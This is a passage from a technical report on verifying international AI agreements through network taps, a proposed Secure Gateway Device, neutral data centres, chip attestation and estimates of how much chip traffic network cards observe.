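Financial markets already use similar equipment. According to nacicankaya, the German stock exchange, Deutsche Börse, has dozens of devices from the network company Arista that capture traffic and timestamp it precisely. The devices run on reconfigurable chips (FPGAs). Regulators rely on such records even though some traders would like to hide what they did. This is good evidence that recorders can keep up with fast links and produce records that hold up in a dispute. As with Amazon's Nitro cards, it is weaker evidence that they can resist tampering, because the party that houses the equipment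 is not the suspect.

### What a tap would record in each place

A Verifier could put taps at the edge of the data centre, on the network that connects the servers to storage, or on the network between AI chips.

| Place | Traffic a tap could record | What it would miss | Proposed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Prompts, answers, job instructions and administrators' commands | Work whose data stay inside | All traffic |
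| Storage network | Training data, model weights and checkpoints | Extra use of a model already loaded | Hashes of all traffic |
| Network between AI chips | Gradients, activations and key-value caches | Exchanges below the tapped level, such as those within a rack | A random sample |

nacicankaya would start at the edge, where the traffic is light and has only a few fibres to travel on. He estimates that a group of 256 Hopper chips (the H100's generation) running a language model could produce 385,000 tokens per second. If each token leaves in a message of about 250 bytes, the group sends 0.77 Gb/s. A data centre with 200,000 such chips would send about 600 Gb/s, which is less than the rated speed of a single ConnectX-8 card. The estimate covers little besides the model's answers, so real traffic could be much heavier, but even 100 times as much would be manageable.

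Edge taps also have a strong logical advantage, because the Prover has to get instructions to its chips and get the results out. If the taps captured all of this traffic perfectly and data had no other way out of the building, the Verifier would in principle need no taps anywhere else. In practice, inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and transmitters, and the Prover might conceal signals in traffic that looks innocent. An edge tap makes it harder to get the results of a secret computation out but, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, does not directly prevent the computation itself.

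Taps on the storage network are nacicankaya's second priority. They could show which datasets a training run read, when it saved a checkpoint and which model the chips loaded. Storage traffic comes in bursts. Documentation for DeepSeek's storage system indicates peaks of about 40 GB/s and an average of about 3 GB/s. Several groups of servers could therefore share one set of recording hardware if the Prover does not run all its storage links at full speed at once, a condition the taps themselves could check.

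The network between AI chips offers the most direct evidence of joint work, but it carries far too much data to record in full. nacicankaya estimates that one 256-chip group's links to other groups could have a total capacity of 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the group's estimated edge traffic. He proposes a splitter on every link and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recording hardware. Recording 0.01% of the capacity would produce about 20 gigabits per second. The Prover could not tell which transfers the hardware would record, and a single block of gradients is distinctive enough to identify the calculation that produced it.

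The sampling rate determines how small a secret job the Verifier could find. Suppose each transfer has a one in 10,000 chance of being in the sample. A secret run that made 50,000 transfers over the tapped links would avoid the sample with probability (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A run that made only 500 would avoid it about 95% of the time. These figures assume that the Verifier would recognise a secret transfer in the sample. To make this easier, nacicankaya proposes that the Prover label each transfer with its job, layer and training step, so that a checker knows where in the declared work to look.

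Where the recorders are placed also matters. A recorder between racks misses traffic inside each rack, as a network card does. A recorder between pods might miss an entire training run, because Google can join more than 9,000 of its AI chips in one pod.

### From declaration to result

The taps would be part of a longer procedure, which nacicankaya and Cankaya and colleagues describe in similar terms.

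1. The Prover declares how it is using its chips, including the models, code and data.
2. The tap reads the passing packets, hashes their contents in groups and adds the time.
3. The Verifier receives the hashes and times. The Prover keeps the data.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes and challenges the Prover to account for them.
5. The Prover sends the matching data to a secure facility, along with whatever the facility needs to repeat the declared work.
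6. The facility checks that the data produce the recorded hash, reruns the declared computation to see whether it yields the same data, and tests whether the work followed the agreed rules.
7. The Verifier learns only the result.

The hashes act as commitments, so the Prover cannot change its account after learning which ones the Verifier has picked. The tap can stay simple because all the difficult analysis happens later and elsewhere.

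The tap does have to parse each packet, because in Cankaya and colleagues' design it hashes only the contents. If it hashed everything on the wire, the Prover would need to store every header as well. Operators don't usually keep headers, and one missing random number would make the hash impossible to reproduce.

In an example challenge, the model answers one prompt with 120 tokens and a second with 70, and each token leaves in its own packet. The device makes one hash for every 150 packets, so the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. The remaining 40 tokens go into the next hash. The Prover keeps an index of which pieces belong to which hash. If the Verifier challenges the first hash, the Prover uses the index to find both prompts and the relevant parts of both answers, and sends them to the secure facility. The facility must then recreate the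 exact stream of 150 packets and obtain the same hash.

Grouping more packets under each hash reduces the number of hashes the Verifier must store but increases the amount of work the facility must recompute for each challenge. One hash per packet would require storing an enormous number of hashes, while one hash per month would require recomputing a month's work to answer a single challenge.

For a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the Prover would have to store at most about 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) of edge traffic per year. The Verifier would have to store another 200 petabytes if it kept one hash per packet, or about 1.3 petabytes if it kept one hash per 150 packets. Most of the Prover's data is repetitive formatting around each token, which the Prover could compress or regenerate.

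Hashing has a weakness if the contents are easy to guess. A language model typically picks each token from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If the device hashed tokens one at a time inside a predictable message, the Verifier could compute all 200,000 possible hashes in advance and read the model's answers straight from the log. Longer groups are harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues take the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip, 200 trillion hashes per second, which gives 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each point in a sentence, the longest sequence of *n* tokens that the chip could exhaust in that time follows from

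1,000ⁿ = 5.2 × 10²⁰, so *n* ≈ 7.

The recommended minimum is ten tokens per message, which allows 10³⁰ plausible sequences. The same chip would need more than 100 million years to try them all. Hashing 100 packets together would also solve the problem, as would including details that the Verifier cannot predict, such as exact timestamps.

Encrypted traffic is a bigger problem for a tap than for a secure network card that does the encrypting itself. The tap can still hash the encrypted data, but the facility needs the key to read it. If the owner's servers hold the key, the Prover can store it and hand it over after the session ends. If the AI chips hide the key from the owner, as confidential computing is designed to do, even a cooperative Prover could not supply it. nacicankaya mainly proposes leaving such encryption off the tapped links. The operator would then lose some protection against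 its own staff and intruders, although edge taps might help detect stolen data as it leaves.

The procedure is also harder to apply between AI chips, where the Prover could not practically store all the data. The Prover might recompute a challenged transfer, but a hash matches only if every bit is the same, and large AI workloads do not always repeat exactly. nacicankaya considers exact repetition possible but speculative. He suggests instead that the taps store the few transfers they sample. The recorder would then hold pieces of the Prover's gradients or activations instead of harmless hashes, so the Prover would have much more reason to worry about who could open it.

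*Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines a more ambitious version with taps close enough to the AI chips to sample their kernels, the small programs the chips run. Secure computers would rerun some kernels to confirm that the instructions do what the Prover claims. They would then check whether the kernels and the other sampled data could have come only from the declared software. No complete method yet exists for this second check.

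### A neutral data centre for the checks

Neither side would want to send its secrets to a secure facility that the other controls. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties to an agreement would build, maintain and secure together. It would run sensitive checks without giving either side access to the data.

Suppose an agreement forbids the wide release of any model that gives too much help with biological weapons. A tap on the storage network has recorded the hash of a model's weights as the chips loaded them. The Prover sends the weights to the neutral data centre, and the Verifier sends a set of test questions. The computers there confirm that the weights match the recorded hash, put the questions to the model and report whether it passed. The Verifier never sees the weights, and it can keep some questions secret so that the Prover cannot train the model to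 do well on those questions alone.

Harack and colleagues propose that both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* instead describes a smaller "trusted cluster" in which the Verifier supplies and operates the computers, because it needs to know that the results are correct. The Prover, or someone it trusts, controls the room around them to make sure that nothing leaks. The Prover's guards can limit the cluster's outside connections, block radio signals and stop operators from carrying storage devices out.

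Even then, the Verifier may need some of the Prover's own type of chip to repeat a computation accurately, and those chips might contain hidden flaws that help the Prover. The Verifier could have the Prover convert the code to run on other hardware, then compare the results, or it could surround the suspect chips with processors and network equipment from its own suppliers. Emulating the chips entirely in software would avoid the problem, but one expert warned that this might be 10,000 times slower.

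Harack and colleagues also describe a way to check a model before anyone can use it. The Prover's data centre would encrypt the finished model with one key from each side, so neither side could open it alone. The Verifier would release its key after the model had passed its tests in the neutral data centre. The Prover would already have paid for the training, so it would have a strong incentive to cooperate. But it would also be giving its rival the power to withhold a very expensive model during a dispute.

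A building that handles the secrets of several states would be an obvious target for spies. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study that found that few, if any, institutions could withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. They list a realistic plan for a neutral data centre among the research still needed. The parties would also have to agree on its location, which affects what each could seize or lose if the agreement collapsed.

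### The Secure Gateway Device

The most detailed design for a recorder of this kind is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues proposed in April 2026. It is an active tap for the edge of a data centre. Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted, and a gateway near the entrance decrypts it. The device would sit just behind this gateway, where prompts and answers are readable and traffic has not yet been split among individual servers. A large data centre would probably need many such devices, perhaps one per pod. The AI chips would have no connection to the outside world except through these devices.

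An answer on its way out would go through these stages:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites any header fields that the Prover could otherwise choose freely, such as certain port numbers.
2. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. The Verifier's hash processor computes a hash from the contents of each group of packets, and the packets continue to the user.
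4. The hash leaves on a separate fibre, where a splitter gives the Prover a copy.
5. A timing device under the Prover's control sends the hashes on to the Verifier at regular intervals.
6. Another splitter, after the timing device, lets the Verifier's hash processor confirm that the Prover has not changed them.

The first two stages reduce the Prover's opportunities for hidden signalling, and the fifth reduces the Verifier's. Without the fifth stage, a dishonest hash processor could send correct hashes but leak the Prover's secrets through tiny differences in their timing.

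The splitters make a shared trusted processor unnecessary. The Prover has the original data, so it can compute each hash on its own computers and compare it with the copy from the splitter. If the Verifier's processor sent anything else, such as a fragment of a customer's prompt, the Prover would notice the extra bits. If the processor recorded a false hash, the Prover could object immediately instead of discovering the problem during a challenge months later. One-way optical parts called isolators stop the Prover from interfering with the signal through the splitter. Both sides can also record when each hash arrives, so neither has to rely on the other's clock.

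The new values for the header fields have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who could guess some of them might hijack a connection. But if either side chose them, it could use them to carry a message. The design therefore uses a coin-flip protocol. Each side picks a random string of bits and sends the other a commitment to it. Once both have committed, they reveal their strings and combine them with exclusive-or, which gives 1 where the strings differ and 0 where they agree. If the Prover picked 1011 and the Verifier 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side picked its string at random. The two sides prepare long lists of these values in advance and use them in strict order, so each can check through its own splitter that the warden wrote the right value into each field.

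The warden has to keep a record of its changes. If it replaces a port number in a request, it has to restore the original number in the reply or the connection will fail. For TCP, the standard method for reliable internet connections, it also has to adjust the sequence numbers in every packet. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this record takes about 200 bytes of memory per connection.

Separate recorders remove the need for a processor that both sides trust, but only at the recording stage. If the checks took place in a jointly verified data centre, the two sides would still have to inspect and accept its processors. The "trusted cluster" comes closer to avoiding that, because the Prover can distrust the computers and rely on its control of the room. The recorder's physical security is a separate problem for both sides. The Prover can use the splitters to see what leaves on the fibres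 they cover, but they would not reveal a hidden radio transmitter. The Verifier has to keep the Prover from tampering with equipment in the Prover's own building.

Most of the design has not yet been built. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a 100 Gb/s link. They expected Python to be slow and argue that purpose-built hardware would be fast. Other researchers have built active wardens on network switches that handle 100 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve hashing circuits could process about 410 Gb/s while using only 13% of a mid-range FPGA. These are good reasons to think that each part can be fast enough, but they don't show that the parts would work together under attack.

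Cankaya and colleagues say the setup still needs testing. They propose a demonstration with one server running a model, one server for verification and an FPGA-based gateway, which they expect would take a small team of engineers a few months. The demonstration would show whether the recording and checking steps work together. Specialists would still have to try to break the system, and physical security would be much harder in a full-size data centre.

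### Adding a device or replacing the card

nacicankaya considers both ways of getting a recorder onto the network. An operator could replace existing equipment with versions that do the old job and also record, or add a "bump in the wire" and leave the rest alone. He expects the added device to be more practical in the near term because it is less disruptive. An operator could install splitters and recorders without asking the makers of its network cards for new firmware, although some links would need new optical parts first. If a recorder on a splitter's side branch failed, the Verifier would lose evidence but the training run would continue. A faulty replacement card could cut a server off from its network.

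He concedes that replacement has one potential advantage. It could separate different kinds of traffic in a way that the Verifier can check. In some data centres, storage traffic and ordinary network traffic share the same switches. A tap on a shared link can only tell them apart by their packet headers, and the Prover might send data by an unexpected route. If the operator is replacing switches and other equipment anyway, it can give each kind of traffic its own physical network. The Verifier could then tell from a cable's location what that cable should carry. With added devices alone, the Verifier would need taps at several points along each route to get similar assurance.

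A secure card can also block forbidden traffic, which a splitter cannot do. This matters if the parties want to prevent violations, not just discover them.

The two approaches overlap. The working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes modified network cards among its network taps and treats flexHEG as a closely related proposal. One of the precedents that nacicankaya cites for secure recording hardware is a network card that Infodas, a German company, makes for classified networks. Infodas configures the card's FPGA in a secure facility after manufacture, so that the chip factory cannot know in advance which circuits to sabotage. The card is approved for German, EU and NATO information up to SECRET.

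## The case for relying on the AI chips' own attestation

Network cards and cable recorders observe an AI chip from outside. The chip itself is closer to the computation, and recent chips can already sign statements identifying themselves and their firmware. If a Verifier could trust those statements, there would be much less reason to build an outside observer.

NVIDIA developed its chips' confidential computing feature for customers such as hospitals that want to use rented chips without letting the cloud company see their data. Harack and colleagues treat confidential computing as one of two ways to make AI computation verifiable, and the other is new hardware on the network. Some of the leading AI chips already support it, so they think it could soon cover an important share of the world's AI computing.

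Attested chips could also provide information that a network record lacks. Suppose two states agree on a training program that counts its own calculations, hashes the data it reads and lists the machines with which it exchanges gradients. If signed reports confirm that all 16,000 chips in a training run are running that program, the Verifier gets this information directly instead of inferring it from network traffic. The program could also account for NVLink transfers and for work that never leaves a single chip, neither of which a network card can observe. But developers change their code constantly, so the states would have to approve every new version or agree on a small logging layer that stays the same while the code above it changes.

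### How a chip shows what it is running

According to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the server's main processor must have a matching feature from Intel or AMD, because the customer's program starts there and sends the AI chip its instructions.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into the chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* adds that software, firmware and the rest of the server never have access to this key.
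2. When the chip starts, secure boot blocks any firmware that NVIDIA has not signed. The chip also measures its firmware and settings, which means that it records hashes of them.
3. The main processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the server. The server's owner cannot read its memory.
4. The driver, the software in the virtual machine that controls the AI chip, agrees on a secret session key with the chip's firmware.
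5. The chip signs its measurements. A checking service, usually NVIDIA's own, compares them with the values for genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail.
6. After a pass, programs can run on the chip. The owner of a secret model can now safely send the key that decrypts it.
7. When the work ends, the system clears the chip and destroys the session keys.

Step 4 uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a line that others can read. In a small example, each side raises 5 to a secret power and sends the remainder after division by 23. The driver picks 7 and sends 17, and the chip picks 3 and sends 10. The driver then raises 10 to the power 7, the chip raises 17 to the power 3, and both get a remainder of 14, which is the shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees only 17 and 10 could find it by trying every possible power, but real systems use numbers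 far too large for that.

The main processor and the AI chip use the session key to encrypt everything that passes between them. The driver puts the encrypted data in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that other parts of the server can read. The chip then copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it there. Blackwell chips can skip the buffer if the processor supports a newer method. Message counters stop an attacker from reusing a recorded message, as they do in Giantsidi and colleagues' network card.

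The chip's report in step 5 covers the chip's firmware and settings, but not the training program. Evidence about the program has to come from the main processor, which measures the virtual machine. NVIDIA's service can check the two reports together. To learn what a chip was computing, a Verifier would have to trust two devices, often from two companies, and make sure that the measured part of the virtual machine included the program. The check also typically happens once, at start-up, so the Verifier would have to rely on the approved program itself for any information about the following weeks.

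Confidential computing slows AI workloads only slightly. NVIDIA compared the speed of a large language model with the feature on and off, in fourteen combinations of prompt length and number of users. The loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged about 3.9%. Only two of the fourteen results reached the "98% of performance" that NVIDIA advertises. Even a 7.5% loss might be acceptable in an agreement between states. But the test used an already trained model on a single type of server, so it did not measure the loss when training across thousands of chips.

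### How many chips one protected group can cover

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for confidential computing on its Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin chips. Older chips such as the A100 don't support it. The three supported generations differ in how many chips can share one confidential virtual machine and in whether they encrypt NVLink traffic between chips.

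| Generation | Largest protected group | NVLink traffic within the group | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 chips | not encrypted | white paper |
| Blackwell | 8 chips | encrypted | white paper and a user's report |
| Rubin | 72 chips | encrypted | NVIDIA's product claims |

On Hopper servers, the eight-chip mode encrypts data moving between the chips and the main processor but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. NVIDIA dropped the NVLink encryption to improve performance. Attestation in this mode checks the four NVLink switches as well as the eight chips, but someone who managed to attach equipment to the links could read gradients, or perhaps change them, while every signed report still looked correct.

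Blackwell closes that gap with encryption circuits for NVLink, but software support came later. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that NVLink did not appear on a confidential machine with eight chips. Someone replied that a later release would add support, and a user eventually confirmed that eight-chip B200 systems worked.

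For Rubin, NVIDIA claims "the first rack-scale trusted execution environment", meaning that the protected area covers a whole rack. According to the trade outlet VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection among 72 AI chips, 36 main processors and the NVLink network that joins them. A protected group would be nine times as large as before and would cover the in-rack traffic that a network card cannot observe.

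The August 2025 white paper covers only Hopper and Blackwell, so it can't confirm any of this. VentureBeat repeats the claim without testing it and says the benefit depends on the attestation working in production. According to Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026), manufacturers were preparing the first Rubin systems for customers in autumn 2026. Outside researchers have therefore had little time to attack them. A Verifier would also have to check more than a hundred devices in each rack as a single system, where one bad device could expose data from the rest.

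Even if the claim holds, it applies only within a rack. A run on 16,000 chips would need 2,000 groups of eight, or 223 Rubin racks. Each group could prove that it was genuine, but 223 separate reports would not show that the racks were working on the same model. The approved program would have to log its connections to other racks, and the Verifier would have to trust the log. A secure network card would record those connections regardless of which program was running. Other companies' AI chips would need equivalent features with their own keys, and the Verifier would have to assess each make separately.

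### Fleet Intelligence, a check run by the chip maker

NVIDIA already uses its chips' signing keys to check equipment in other companies' data centres. It introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional tool to help operators find faulty or idle chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that the tool would do much against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it.

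NVIDIA has since moved toward requiring Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to register with the tool to become official NVIDIA partners. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. NVIDIA said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

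The operator installs a small open-source program on each server. NVIDIA says the program sends it data on temperature, power, usage and the condition of the links. Once a day, or on demand, the program also collects signed measurements from each chip, and NVIDIA's attestation service checks whether they match the expected values. This is good evidence of identity, because a counterfeit chip would not have a valid key. But the signed check works only on Blackwell and Rubin, which excludes earlier chips such as the A100 and H100. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS, a nonprofit, traced chips of both these models through regional smuggling routes.

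The evidence of location is weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA's software estimates it partly from network delays. In principle, delays can set a firm limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a chip answers a trusted server after *t* seconds, its distance from the server is at most

200,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer but cannot make it seem closer if the answer carries the chip's own signature. NVIDIA has not shown that its tool checks location this strictly. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes operators assigning machines to locations themselves but describes no automatic check of what they enter. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence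 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA gave neither a start date for the requirement nor a method for verifying location in an audit.

Fleet Intelligence's program collects data only about the machines, not their workloads. A chip at full power might be training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. TecnoAndroid points out that knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it, since a company can rent chips abroad without importing any. An operator could pass every identity and location check while a customer carried out an undeclared training run.

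The tool shows that daily attestation is practical for a very large number of chips, but also how much such a system can depend on one company. NVIDIA makes the chips, supplies the expected values, runs the service that checks the reports and chooses which customers must take part. The American government can accept this more easily than other governments can because it has legal power over NVIDIA. Even so, NVIDIA will continue to visit customers' sites to confirm that its products are still there.

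### When the evidence comes from the suspect's own chips

A Prover who extracted the key from one chip could sign a report that passed the Verifier's checks while the chip did something else. As in Shavit's scheme, the Verifier would also have to trust the chip maker not to sign dishonest firmware.

A company other than the chipmaker can check a chip's attestation reports, but it may still depend on the chipmaker. For example, Intel offers a service that can check reports from NVIDIA's chips using Intel's own software. The service gets the expected values from NVIDIA and relies on NVIDIA to confirm whether a chip's certificate is still valid.

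Confidential computing, like Amazon's Nitro cards, comes from commercial clouds, where the customer chooses the program and someone else owns the building. Under an AI agreement, the Prover might both choose the program and own the building, with help from a national laboratory. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the chip's PCIe connection, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Security researchers have published physical attacks that weaken protections of this kind.

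The feature's privacy rules could make a false report harder to catch. In confidential mode, the chip turns off its performance counters, which record what its circuits are doing, because a spy could use them to work out a customer's activity. It also disables a common debugging connection and gives the server's management module only basic information about the chip's health. An inspector who doubted a signed report would have few other readings from the chip to compare it with.

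To prevent physical attacks, Harack and colleagues would extend the inspection and monitoring planned for the neutral data centre to every relevant data centre, so that nobody can open a server or attach a probe unseen. This is reasonable, since physical attacks require someone to reach the machine. But the parties would have to put seals, cameras or inspectors around thousands of servers, which reduces the appeal of a method that was supposed to need no new equipment. Monitoring the building also wouldn't stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw over the network. Harack and colleagues put the resilience of confidential computing to extremely sophisticated cyberattacks at the top of their list of research needs.

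### Two independent roots of trust

They also suggest running both approaches in parallel, each with its own root of trust, the component that its other guarantees depend on. For confidential computing this is the key and start-up circuits inside the AI chip, and for the network approach it is the recording hardware. The chips would sign commitments to the code and data they used, while the network hardware would separately commit to the traffic. To hide a training run, a Prover would then have to falsify both records and make them agree.

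Suppose a Prover has a 10% chance of defeating either system without being caught. If the two are fully independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Now add a 5% chance of a shared failure, such as corrupt guards who let the Prover tamper with everything. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06,

or 6%. The percentages are invented, but they show that a modest shared weakness can cancel most of the benefit of a second system.

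One obvious overlap would arise if NVIDIA made both the AI chips and the network cards that produce the two records, because all the keys would then come from one company. A card or recorder from a different maker would be better. The records also have to be comparable, which is difficult if the chips encrypt their traffic before it reaches the recorder. In Harack and colleagues' plan, both approaches send their commitments to the same kind of neutral data centre for checking. Running them in parallel gives the Verifier two independent records, but a failure in that data centre could undermine both.

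## How much of the chips' traffic a network card sees

A network card does not see the traffic its chip exchanges over the scale-up network, whereas an attested chip could in principle report on all its own traffic. The card therefore falls short of the ideal Interlock that Petrie and Aarne described. How far short depends mostly on how many chips share the scale-up network, which ranges from eight to 9,600 in current products.

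### Link speeds in a server, a rack and a pod

The smallest common layout is a server with eight AI chips. Supermicro, a server maker, sells one with eight NVIDIA B300 chips and eight ConnectX-8 cards, one for each chip. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack is the next size up, with 72 chips. Google builds much larger groups from tensor processing units (TPUs), its own AI chips. Google announced the TPU 8t in April 2026, and its *Our eighth generation TPUs* describes pods of 9,600 of these chips.

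The table gives the speed per chip in one direction. NVIDIA's NVLink figures combine both directions, so the table halves them.

| System | Chips on one scale-up network | Scale-up speed per chip | NIC speed per chip | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | 8 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 |
| Rubin NVL8 server | 8 | 1,800 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 18 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s | 9 |
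| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, at launch | 72 | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s | 9 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, current specifications | 72 | 1,500 GB/s | 225 GB/s | 6.7 |
| TPU 8t pod | 9,600 | 1,200 or 2,400 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 24 or 48 |

The figures for the GB300 rack come from StorageReview. The Vera Rubin rack has two rows because NVIDIA's numbers have changed. At launch, NVIDIA listed 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per chip, in both directions combined. The rack is now in full production, and NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s without explaining the reduction. It also lists slightly more network bandwidth than before, probably because it now counts the rack's BlueField-4 cards, since one 800 Gb/s card shared by four chips would add exactly 25 GB/s per chip.

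NVIDIA lists 1.6 TB/s of network bandwidth for the Rubin server but doesn't say whether that counts both directions. Scan's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8*, a reseller's page, lists eight single-port cards. At 800 Gb/s per port, they could send 0.8 TB/s in total, half of NVIDIA's figure, so that figure must include both directions.

ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* reports that each TPU 8t has 19.2 terabits per second of bandwidth inside the pod and 400 gigabits per second outside it. The bandwidth inside is 48 times the bandwidth outside if both figures count directions the same way, or 24 times if only the first adds the two directions together. As a rough check on the second figure, Google Cloud says that Virgo, the network between pods, can join 134,000 chips at up to 47 petabits per second, or about 350 gigabits per second per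 chip.

The ratios do not show NICs steadily falling behind the links inside a rack or pod. NVIDIA doubled both speeds between the GB300 and the launch version of the Vera Rubin rack. According to *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026), it doubled the network speed by raising the number of ConnectX cards in a rack from 72 to 144, all of which a secure-card scheme would have to cover. Google Cloud says that the TPU 8t has twice the previous generation's bandwidth inside the pod and up to four times its bandwidth outside.

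NICs see a shrinking share of the chips' traffic mainly because scale-up networks are joining more chips. The NVL72 joins nine times as many as the eight-chip server, and NVIDIA's *Cloud and Data Center Solutions* lists a rack of 256 smaller chips, the Groq 3 LPX, for running models. nacicankaya expects NVIDIA to follow with the NVL576, a single rack of 576 chips. Customers can already buy 576 Rubin chips as a SuperPOD, which Lockwood describes as a block of eight NVL72 racks. Data moving between racks in a SuperPOD passes through NICs, whereas all 576 chips in an NVL576 could exchange data without them.

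### Which work crosses the cards

If every link in a GB300 rack ran at full speed, the NICs would carry a tenth of the bytes. Real jobs load the links much less evenly.

Suppose a model has 400 billion weights in 128 layers, and each layer passes on 16,000 numbers per token. The operator spreads each copy of the model over 16 eight-chip servers, putting eight layers on each server and splitting every layer across that server's eight chips. Each copy processes 128,000 tokens per training step.

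Inside a server, the chips add up their partial results four times per layer, twice on the way forward through the model and twice on the way back. At two bytes per number, each sum involves about 4.1 GB of data. With the usual method, every chip sends 1.75 times that amount, so over eight layers it sends

4.1 GB × 1.75 × 4 × 8 ≈ 230 GB

over NVLink. Through its NIC, the chip sends the gradients for its own 3.1 billion weights. These take up 6.25 GB, and averaging them with the other copies requires sending nearly twice as much, or 12.5 GB. Activations for the neighbouring servers add about 1 GB. The NIC's share of the bytes is therefore

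13.5 / (230 + 13.5) ≈ 0.06,

or 6%.

In an NVL72 rack, a whole copy of the model could fit on 64 chips, so its activations would never reach a NIC. Its gradients still would, because the other copies are in other racks. The NICs' share of the chips' traffic would barely change, at about 5%, because each chip would hold twice as many layers, which doubles both its gradients and its traffic inside the rack. A TPU 8t pod has room for 75 copies of 128 chips each, so the share would be zero if the operator needed no more than 75 copies.

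A card's record is more useful for observing training than these percentages suggest, because gradients are the best evidence that separate racks are working on one model. But a card that handles 6% of the bytes cannot account for most of what the chips did.

The layout can make an even bigger difference when a finished model answers questions. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts sit on different chips, so the chips must exchange data at every layer that contains experts. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi, explains that in a 72-chip rack this exchange stays on NVLink. With eight-chip servers, the data goes through the NICs whenever a token is sent to an expert on another server.

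DeepSeek's groups of 144 chips show how large the effect could be. If the experts sit evenly across the group and tokens use them equally, only 8 in 144 exchanges stay within a server, and the NICs carry the other 94%. If the same group occupied two NVL72 racks, the NICs would carry half. If newer chips with more memory allowed the model to fit in one rack, the NICs would carry none. Lambda, a cloud company, advertises the NVL72's ability to keep joint operations local, which also keeps that traffic out of a network card's view.

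Some of this traffic would still leave the rack. A key-value cache has to cross a NIC if the chips that process the prompt are in a different rack from those that generate the answer. NVIDIA also describes ConnectX-9 as a way to extend expert exchanges beyond the rack, so it apparently expects some models to need more than 72 chips.

### A training run inside one pod

According to nacicankaya, Google's pods are large enough that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one pod, without any of its traffic passing through a recorder placed between pods. Secure network cards at the same boundary would also miss the run.

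A TPU 8t pod has enough memory for a large training job. NVIDIA's example of such a job is a model with 10 trillion weights, which would need 160 terabytes (TB) at 16 bytes per weight, a common allowance for training. The pod has 2,000 TB.

Speed is a tighter limit. Google rates the pod at 121 exaflops, or 121 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second. This is probably the rate for four-bit arithmetic, which Converge Digest says the chip supports. Training usually needs more precision, so the pod might train at a quarter of the rated speed, or about 30 exaflops. Llama 3's 16,000 H100s had a combined speed of about 16 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. If the pod ran at 30 exaflops with the same efficiency, it could repeat their 54-day run in about 29 days. A run ten times as large would take more than nine months.

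Most developers would not wait that long. Google Cloud says its software can now join more than a million chips, or over 100 pods, in one training cluster, and a run on such a cluster would send gradients between pods. But a Prover who wanted to hide a run could accept a slower schedule. So nacicankaya's claim holds for a moderately large run or a Prover willing to wait, but probably not for the largest runs at the pace developers want.

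He also thinks a single NVL576 rack could train a model at today's frontier, which looks optimistic. If its chips were as fast as current Rubin chips, the rack would need about a year to repeat the Llama 3 run in 16-bit arithmetic, or about three months in 8-bit, and leading developers have since done much larger runs. A current 72-chip Rubin rack would take eight times as long. For now, training a very large model on NVIDIA's hardware in a reasonable time requires many racks, and the gradients sent between them will normally pass through NICs.

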